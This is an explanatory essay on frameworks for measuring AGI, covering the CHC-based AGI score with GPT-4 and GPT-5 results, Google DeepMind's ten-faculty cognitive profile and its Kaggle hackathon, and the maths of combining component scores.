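*g* is a general ability that affects all four tests, and *b* is a broad ability, which is verbal for two of the tests and spatial for the other two. *e* covers everything else that affects a score, such as a skill that only one test needs or a bad night's sleep. If the scores and abilities all have a variance of 1, and the influences are uncorrelated with one another, two tests of the same broad ability correlate at 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and two tests that share only *g* correlate at 0.6² = 0.36. Factor analysis estimates the weights from the correlations.

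In this example, *g* accounts for 36% of the differences between people on each test. In the studies Carroll reanalysed, it typically accounted for about 40%. Deary and colleagues say that nobody knows what causes *g*, although two different sets of tests will rank people in much the same order.

The method produces a hierarchy when applied to dozens of tests. Narrow abilities, such as remembering arbitrary pairs of things, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as visual processing, are above them, and *g* is at the top. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky, 2025) gives the current count as more than 80 narrow abilities and about eight broad ones.

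Psychologists call this Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll, but the three never agreed on a single theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test designer Richard Woodcock negotiated the joint name with Horn and Carroll in 1999, because people working on two sets of tests for the same publisher needed a common vocabulary. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who also worked on the AGI score, now prefers to speak of CHC theories in the plural.

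Critics have complained that test designers used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to build their tests and then used the results to confirm the theory. McGrew accepts that this criticism had some merit in the early years, but cites a later analysis of six sets of tests, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 of the 66 tests. This is good evidence about how abilities group together in people, but it doesn't show whether they group the same way in machines.

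### From the theory to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency, which correspond roughly to generality and performance in the Levels of AGI framework.

The score has ten components worth 10% each. Eight match the broad abilities that Niileksela and colleagues list: general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The other two are mathematics and a combined reading and writing component. Some versions of CHC theory count these as broad abilities too, but Niileksela and colleagues treat them as academic skills, which people learn mainly through teaching.

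The score doesn't include a general factor, so the dispute between Horn and Carroll about it matters little here. Reasoning tests strongly predict how people perform on other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't give them extra weight, because the link may not hold for AI. "General" in their definition therefore means only that a system covers many abilities, whether or not those abilities are related.

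Each component breaks down into narrower abilities, and most of these into tasks worth one or two percentage points. The rules for awarding points vary:

- In mathematics, a system gets one point for rudimentary ability and another for proficiency in each of five areas, from arithmetic to calculus.
- In science, it gets two points for proficiency in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, and nothing more for the third.
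- In visual perception, it gets two points for one of five tasks, such as captioning a picture, and the other two points only if it can do all five.
- In induction, it solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver chooses the pattern that completes a grid. It gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and two for reaching the 90th, once with the puzzles described in words and once with images.

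Hendrycks and colleagues match many of their tasks to a narrow ability in CHC theory, but they name no such ability for planning, understanding other people's beliefs, avoiding invented facts or speaking in a natural voice. They presumably added these tasks because they matter for AI.

Full marks are also harder to get than the definition suggests. They require reaching the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, which only one person in ten does, and the standard for proficient algebra is a state or national mathematics competition. One point requires making a short video of, say, a bear catching a fish, which no adult can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, not just someone with a degree. A system could therefore equal most graduates at everything and still fall short of AGI on their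 scale.

### One component in detail

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Its ten points are divided among nine tasks.

| Type of memory | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Linking text, images and sounds | 2 | Name a person from a face or voice first presented 48 hours ago |
| Associative | Keeping to a user's preferences | 1 | A week later, sign formal emails one way and emails to the user's partner another, without a reminder |
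| Associative | Learning a procedure | 1 | Encrypt a message with an invented cipher, given only the cipher's name |
| Meaningful | Recalling a story | 1 | Explain the plot and motives in a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Recalling a film | 1 | Explain why the characters acted as they did |
| Meaningful | Recalling events in context | 1 | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another |
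| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

For the set of words, Hendrycks and colleagues require the system to recall at least 90% of the original words, and at least 90% of its answers must be from the original set. With 20 words, a system that recalls 18 and adds two wrong ones just passes. Most people would probably fail this after two days unless they had rehearsed the list, and even fewer could redraw a complex circuit.

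The test must take place in a new session, so that the system can't reread the conversation, and with external tools such as web search turned off. Between learning and recall, the system should have "48 hours' worth of experiences". The equivalent for a machine is unclear. A person reading 250 words a minute for 32 waking hours would get through 480,000 words, which a language model can process very quickly.

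The rule on tools is unclear, and different readings could change a system's score by several points. Many chatbots save notes about a user and load them into the next conversation. A chatbot could easily reproduce a phone number two days later if these notes count as part of the system, but it would probably fail if they count as an external tool that it isn't allowed to use.

### Tasks instead of datasets

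Most AI benchmarks are fixed datasets of questions that a computer can mark. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe what a system must be able to do, give some examples, and let testers use the best tests available at the time. They argue that a dataset usually covers only part of the ability it is meant to measure. They also advise testers to reword questions or write new ones of the same kind, to guard against models trained for the test.

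The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score still uses datasets, but mostly to set minimum requirements. To get the four points for avoiding hallucination, for example, a system must answer the specific factual questions in SimpleQA without looking anything up, and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them. In some areas a dataset score is enough by itself. A system that gets more than 95% on a well-known set of arithmetic word problems earns both arithmetic points, as long as the tester has checked for memorised answers.

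Anyone can grade an AI system, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different estimates and readers to decide which are reasonable. This makes the score easy to update, but it also means no single figure is authoritative. For example, two honest graders could disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, a judgment worth two points. There are no published figures on how often graders agree.

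The standards also differ in difficulty. For transcribing speech and for questions about what other people believe, a system has to match measured human results. But the pass mark on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, is 80%, while people average 88.9% on a subset of it, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A system could therefore pass SPACE and still be worse than the average person, although to get any points for visual reasoning it would also have to pass four other datasets, including one on reading clock faces.

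Pass marks can also hide progress. On the same subset of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, but neither score is high enough to earn a point.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture (1) |
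| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction (2), adapting to changed rules (1) |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Visual (3), auditory (2), combining the senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Hallucination (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
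| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds (1), voice (1), rhythm (1), musical judgement (1) |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic (7) |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **43** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The extra point came from working memory, where the summary table had 5% but the detailed scores added up to 4%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different way of averaging the components, quotes the 58% figure.

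GPT-5 gained most in on-the-spot reasoning (seven points), followed by mathematics and auditory processing (six each). Khoja and Hiscott attribute the improvement mainly to image and audio support, a larger context window (the amount of material a model can process at once) and better mathematics. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or audio, and visual and auditory processing account for ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained.

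GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because the model stops learning once its training ends, so on this test it retained nothing from one session to the next. Within a conversation, it got full marks for remembering and rearranging short pieces of text.

GPT-5's speed score is low because it was too slow at seeing, listening and using a mouse. It reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, but each of these is worth one point however fast the system is. According to Khoja and Hiscott, it also sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks, and the delay lowered its score.

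Hendrycks and colleagues call such a mixture of very strong and very weak abilities a jagged profile. Over half of GPT-5's points came from general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, for which AI developers have vast amounts of training data. Mental abilities correlate in people, so this profile would be strange for a person. For example, someone who gets full marks in competition mathematics can usually also remember a story for two days.

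One weakness can lower a system's score in several components. GPT-5 lost six points for visual processing and three for visual working memory. Poor vision probably also explains the two it lost for induction, since Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did better than most people on Raven's matrices described in words but worse than most on the same matrices shown as images. They also mention an engineer who enlarged some grid puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. If perception is the cause, one improvement in vision could raise the score in at least three components.

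### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. Software can load a whole codebase, or last week's conversations, into the context window, and the model can then answer as if it remembered them. They count the context window as working memory, and argue that relying on it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. They would prefer something like a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

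Their other example is a model that looks facts up because it can't reliably recall them. They think this also hides the model's lack of lasting memory for private and changing information, such as what a team decided on Tuesday.

People also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't conclude that they have no memory. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so under their definition a successful workaround counts as a capability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly depart from this by ruling out some methods. However, their claim that workarounds break down over weeks is about performance, and could be checked with a weeks-long test that allowed any method. Their own memory tests mostly last 48 hours, which may be too short to reveal the problem, so the tests rely more on the rules about new sessions and tools.

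### Limits of the score

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and often American, such as naming the current president. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and the score leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict automation. They also note that some dangerous systems, such as an AI able to create a pandemic virus, could arrive before or after AGI.

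They also describe the equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. The number of components affects the result too. Niileksela and colleagues explain that psychologists used to treat memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability, until evidence suggested they were distinct. If the AGI score had combined them into one of nine equally weighted components, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%.

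The most serious warning in "A Definition of AGI" is that the total score can hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten component scores alongside the total.

### Models since GPT-5

In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer systems have overtaken GPT-5, and results on other tests give some idea of where their scores might differ from its score.

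The clearest change is in adapting to new rules, where GPT-5 scored zero. The official task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this ability is related to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. That increase was one of the year's most striking advances, but adaptation is worth only one point out of 100.

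Astra did even better with a second harness, which Forrester says improved the model's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call that a contortion. Forrester also says Astra learned by itself within a single session, but the tests of memory storage begin only when a new session starts. The result therefore doesn't justify awarding any of the ten points for memory storage.

Hallucination was still a problem for some models after GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, far above the 5% limit, while Anthropic's Claude models came close to human rates. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* found that GPT-5.5 led other models on visual puzzles but had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't. Its lead on the puzzles suggests progress in vision, but doesn't show that it could pass all five visual reasoning datasets. Models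 reach a given standard faster each year, but a newer model that thinks for longer may lose points for speed while gaining them for reasoning.

Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary research and engineering can fix every gap in the score except memory storage, which needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped create the score, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast depends on the memory breakthrough, because a system that scores zero on memory storage can't score above 90% overall. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

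The 2028 date is close to a linear extrapolation from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between them, and at that rate it would reach 95% in about September 2028. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the rise came from adding visual and auditory abilities for the first time, which can't be repeated.

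## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and the cognitive profile

The AGI score compares a system with a well-educated adult mostly through fixed pass marks, without giving a sample of adults the same tests. Burnell and colleagues cite it among several efforts that lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. It ranks a system against people on each faculty and gives no overall score.

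Google DeepMind drew its list from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, whereas CHC theory comes mainly from correlations between test scores. Correlations can only reveal abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult can judge depth and knows that a hidden object still exists, so these abilities explain little of the difference between people's scores. DeepMind's list includes both abilities, which a machine may lack.

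### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

The first eight faculties in the table are basic. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require a system to combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues define dozens of sub-abilities but give few test items, so the tasks in the last column are illustrations.

| Faculty | Example of a sub-ability | A task that could test it |
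|---|---|---|
| Perception | Separating sounds that occur together | Transcribe one of two people who are talking at once |
| Generation | Expressing emotion in speech | Read "You're leaving" aloud, first with relief and then with alarm |
| Attention | Ignoring irrelevant information | Answer a question about a report padded with unrelated passages |
| Learning | Learning by watching others | Watch two rounds of an invented card game, then play it |
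| Memory | Remembering to act when a cue arises | Flag the first invoice from a certain supplier, hours after the request |
| Reasoning | Inferring the most likely explanation | Explain why one room in a house is cold |
| Metacognition | Judging one's own confidence | State the chance that each of 100 answers is right |
| Executive functions | Suppressing a habitual response | Sort 50 items by one rule, then by the opposite rule |
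| Problem solving | Intuitive physics | Predict which stack of blocks will fall |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people's beliefs | Say where someone will look for keys that a friend has moved |

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan, for example, would struggle with long jobs. They say researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to practical work.

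The faculties overlap. DeepMind puts ignoring distractions under attention, though psychologists often class it as an executive function. Learning and memory are also hard to separate, but a tester can try by asking a system to apply a new rule right after a lesson and again a week later. A system that fails the first test hasn't learned the rule, and one that passes only the first has failed to remember it.

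The definitions describe what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because those are mechanisms of the human brain. They also separate abilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do. Social cognition includes the ability to deceive and persuade, so a high percentile there could be a cause for concern as well as an achievement. Finding out whether the system tends to deceive people would take a different test.

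### From tasks to a profile

The evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a particular ability, so that testers can tell from a failure which ability is weak. The tasks should be held out, meaning that testers keep them private and no system has trained on them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well in one format, such as multiple choice, for reasons that have little to do with the faculty.

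In the second stage, a large sample of adults with at least upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. In the third stage, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and these ten percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile.

To get a percentile, testers need one score per faculty for every person and every system. The simplest method is to combine the results of all the tasks in that faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the tasks together, might be more robust. In its simplest form, the chance that someone of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* is

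1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>).

Someone whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. Testers can use this model to compare people who did different tasks, which is useful because few volunteers would do hundreds of them.

Either method can hide a weakness inside a faculty. A system with excellent vision and poor hearing might score as average at perception. Burnell and colleagues add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they don't specify how to score one that can't hear. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for auditory processing.

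Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile:

- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten, which few people would be, is likely to do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

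They don't say which of these, if any, would make a system AGI. They illustrate each kind with a chart, but all three charts show hypothetical systems and made-up human scores. The system in the third chart is also stronger than the description requires, since it beats the best person in the sample on every faculty.

Placing a real system would be harder than it looks on the charts, partly because AI systems can give very different answers to the same task on different runs. Suppose a system is truly a little above the median on all ten faculties, but each measured result has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the median. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten results are above the median is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so testers would usually put this system in the first group wrongly. This is why Burnell and colleagues want every estimate reported with its margin of error.

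### Comparison with the AGI score

Both frameworks have ten parts, but Hendrycks and colleagues divide up the mind quite differently.

| Ability | AGI score | Cognitive framework |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Own component | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | Own component | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | Own component | Part of executive functions |
| Seeing and hearing | Two components | Both part of perception |
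| Planning | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Understanding other people's beliefs | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Negotiating and cooperating | Not listed | Part of social cognition |
| Knowing one's own limits | Not listed | Part of metacognition |
| Making images and videos | Part of visual processing | Not listed |
| Speed | Own component | Separate measure for every faculty |

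DeepMind's framework gives a separate result for each faculty, so a system can't make up for poor attention or social cognition with general knowledge and mathematics. The framework omits image generation because Burnell and colleagues count it, along with sensing distance by laser, among the abilities that AI has and people don't. They leave such abilities to a later version.

Speed is a component of the AGI score because it is a broad ability in CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. They would therefore measure speed alongside every faculty. Speed still matters a great deal in practice. For example, a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time. Moving GPT-5 to faster chips might raise its AGI score, but its ten percentiles would stay the same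 unless the tasks had time limits.

The ten faculties do not include creativity, which has its own scale in the OECD's indicators. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively, because people disagree about whether a new idea is good. They cover parts of it under cognitive flexibility, knowledge and problem solving.

*Grownup AGI*, an otherwise favourable commentary, objects that the taxonomy also leaves out curiosity, because it covers solving problems but not noticing which ones are worth solving. Burnell and colleagues could answer that curiosity is a propensity, and that their list includes generating new scientific hypotheses. Even so, a system could have an excellent profile and never look into anything unless asked.

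*Grownup AGI* also objects that the taxonomy doesn't distinguish the forgetting that helps people from the forgetting that helps AI. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as an ability because removing old or wrong information makes storage and retrieval more efficient. A computer might do as well by keeping a customer's old address and marking it as out of date. If only results matter, testers should check whether the system uses the new address, not whether it has deleted the old one.

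### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system, including its instructions and any built-in tools, instead of the model alone. Developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and the parts may not be separable. Testing only the model would also be a poor guide to the product people use. Similarly, people judge a person's intelligence without testing each specialised part of the brain separately.

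The drawback is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Kang and Aaron (2026), in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, give an example from Kaggle, the Google-owned competition platform where they work. An AI company objected to its model's results on a Kaggle benchmark, reran the test with compaction switched on and got much better results. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep going, and Kaggle had left it off for every model.

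GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem. According to AGI Society, the harness behind the higher score preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule, the higher score is the relevant one if the product people use also preserves that reasoning.

Tools can also change which faculty a task measures. For example, web search can turn a memory test into a search test. Giving people the same search tool makes the comparison fair, but the test then compares how well people and the system search. Taking the tool away from both restores the memory test, but the result then describes the system without search, and it may be that nobody uses it that way. Burnell and colleagues leave the decision to the designers of each test. Designers could run the test both ways to show how much the tool contributes.

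### The Kaggle hackathon

In their launch announcement, Burnell and colleagues invited the public to a Kaggle hackathon, running from 17 March to 16 April 2026, to help fill the largest gaps in existing benchmarks. The hackathon covered five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The $200,000 prize fund included two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

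nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from the online forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The article doesn't name that entry or give evidence, and a benchmark can be sound even if a model wrote the description. Judging was always likely to be difficult, though. Kang and Aaron say that assessing creativity still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree is work in itself.

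*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, an entry that won one of the executive functions prizes. The entry consists of simple games whose goals or rules change partway through. In one, the player can gather gold each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces it. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

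In another game, creatures fight in pairs, and the player must learn which ones do well against which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others until about turn 13. The game then reversed the strengths, and the model stuck with its old choice. All five people who tried these battle games found them trivial.

The winner attributes the Qwen model's defeat to both poor working memory and inflexibility, which shows how hard it is to target a single ability. Five testers are also far too few to establish a percentile. The winner admits that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work or show that results hold up when the prompts change, so a good score might not carry over to other tasks.

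*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes another entrant's test of planning, which used staff rotas with 105 to 3,360 slots. Optimisation software can find the best possible rota, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 rather than a pass or fail.

| Model | Small rotas | Medium rotas | Large rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
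| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

Claude was the weakest of these four models on small rotas but second on large ones, so a single planning score would depend on the mix of sizes. The decline doesn't show that the models plan worse than people, who would surely find 3,360 slots hard to fill by hand. A system that could run code might call the same optimisation software, and the test would then measure tool use rather than planning.

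The obvious way to test metacognition is to ask a model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The Turn Bench winner worried that a model might report sensible figures without acting on them, and considered a betting game instead. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and declining to answer wins or loses nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − 4(1 − *p*) dollars on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. A model that maximizes its average winnings will therefore decline only if its confidence is 80% or lower.

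*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry for metacognition, tested seven models on 100 items each, in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest with 0.30. These scores rank the models, but they can't be converted to human percentiles until a sample of people answers the same items.

Results like these can also cover much less than the name of a faculty suggests. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a set of five tests on Kaggle as calibration probes, "not a validated metacognition scale". In DeepMind's taxonomy, calibration is one of four abilities under metacognitive monitoring, which is one of three parts of metacognition.

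### No measured profile yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system. The hackathon produced separate tests for some faculties, but a profile needs private tasks for all ten and results from a large sample of people who have done them. Publishing a benchmark also makes it easier for developers to train on it. The rota test is less vulnerable to this than most, because a program can generate new rotas.

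Google DeepMind's next public benchmark tests reliability. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a set of 544 prompts on 24 November. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the prompts are simple, everyday questions meant to test whether a model answers correctly every time and not just once. A second hackathon offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail.

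Repeating questions can expose a weakness that would mostly go unnoticed in a single run. A model with a 99% chance of answering each of the 544 prompts correctly would get about five wrong if testers asked each prompt once, but it would answer about 52 of them wrong at least once if they asked each prompt ten times.

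## Turning many scores into one: weights, averages and weak links

Google DeepMind's framework gives ten separate results and doesn't combine them, so anyone who wants to know whether a system is AGI has to do so. Every rule for combining them involves an assumption about whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. It does if the results are averaged, but not if the system must meet a minimum standard in every ability.

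GPT-5's AGI score is a good test case because its ten components are so uneven. From general knowledge to speed, GPT-5 earned 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the available marks, with the zero for memory storage.

### Weights

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one option. Someone who mainly wants help with documents might double the weight of the first three components, while someone who thinks schooling explains too much of the scores on those components might halve it.

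| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Double weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 35% | 66% |
| Half weight for the same three | 21% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest component | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's score differs by 16 points between the second and third rows, but its lead over GPT-4 stays between 29 and 32 points in the first three rows. The choice of weights therefore affects the claim that GPT-5 is about halfway to AGI much more than the claim that it improved on GPT-4.

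The weights in a weighted average determine how large a gain in one area offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a system that scores ten points lower on memory can make up for it by scoring ten points higher on mathematics. Other weights change the size of the gain needed, but still allow one score to compensate for another.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a rival AGI scale, uses a weighted geometric mean because it penalises lopsided systems. A zero on that scale needn't mean a complete lack of ability, because the paper suggests setting the bottom of most axes at the performance of a well-tuned language model working alone. A system that did no better than that on one of those axes would presumably score zero overall.

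### The generalized mean

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the generalized mean is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

The exponent *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. If *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, 30. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 18, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lower score, 10. A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 at every value of *p*.

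*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that an ordinary average overstates how general a system is, and that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. It doesn't pick a single exponent. Instead it averages the generalized mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> *M*<sub>*p*</sub> d*p*.

| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
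| 1 (average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

The 58% comes from the early version of GPT-5's scores. The corrected ones lower its coherence score only slightly, to about 23%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because the paper replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. The true figure is zero. The paper makes this change because negative exponents require dividing by the score, which is impossible when the score is zero. Its results match a floor of one millionth of full marks, and it suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. But the AGI score awards whole points, ten to a component, so the smallest detectable result above zero is 10%, far more than a millionth. GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36% with a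 floor of 1% and about 22% with a true zero.

The range of exponents matters even more. GPT-5, which has a zero, scores 24% when the range is −1 to 1, but it would score 46% with a range of 0 to 1 and about 12% with a range of −3 to 1. This is because nearly all of the total for a system with a zero comes from the positive exponents. The paper uses −1 to 1 because lower exponents reduce almost any uneven profile to zero, while an ordinary average can hide a complete failure. This is a sensible compromise, but it rests on a judgement about how much strengths should offset weaknesses, and nobody has measured how much they actually do.

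The paper supports the 24% figure with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a separate set of visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%, which are closer to 24% than to 58%. The paper also compares GPT-4's 7% with its 6% on a different reasoning test. This evidence is weak because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and an easier set would have matched the plain average instead.

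### How much one zero matters

The paper also includes a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of zero. This change raises the plain average from 58% to 61% and the coherence score from 24% to about 55%.

About two-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's coherence score and a perfect one depends on whether GPT-5 can earn three points for memory storage. That may depend on whether graders count a chatbot's saved notes as part of the system. Their choice would hardly change the ordinary average.

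The effect of a strict rule also depends on the level at which testers apply it, because each component is itself an average of narrower abilities. GPT-5 got 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on adapting to changed rules, which makes up a tenth of that component. If testers combined the narrower abilities with a weighted geometric mean and the same tiny floor, its reasoning score would fall to 19%, or to 5% with an unweighted geometric mean. The more finely testers divide an ability, the more likely some part of it is to score zero.

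Changing the rule can also change how systems rank. The paper applies its coherence measure to 17 AI benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro leads with 67%. Behind it, GPT-5.1 has a higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%), but Claude scores higher on coherence (about 40% to 37%). The main reason is a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

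### Above the median on everything

One natural way to define AGI is as a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, a profile from Burnell and colleagues. This standard sounds modest because half of all people are above the median on any given faculty.

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the chance would be ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities correlate, so the true figure is higher. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. We can produce such scores by drawing eleven numbers at random from the same bell curve, one for each faculty and one extra, and subtracting the extra number from each of the other ten. The median result is zero, so a person is above the median on every faculty only if the extra number is the lowest of the eleven, which happens 1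 time in 11.

A definition based on this rule would exclude about ten people in eleven, including nearly everyone we would call typical. For half of people to pass on all ten faculties, testers would have to lower the bar to about the 14th percentile on each, or about the 7th if the faculties were independent.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system with this profile can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But if a system is just above the median on every faculty, about 10 people in 11 would still beat it on at least one, because by the same arithmetic only 1 person in 11 is below the median on all of them.

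*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a more flexible version, with a separate threshold for each family of abilities at each level. A level could require a low score for social interaction and a high one for reasoning, for example. Within each family, though, a system's score is its worst result on any test battery, so adding a battery can lower the score but never raise it.

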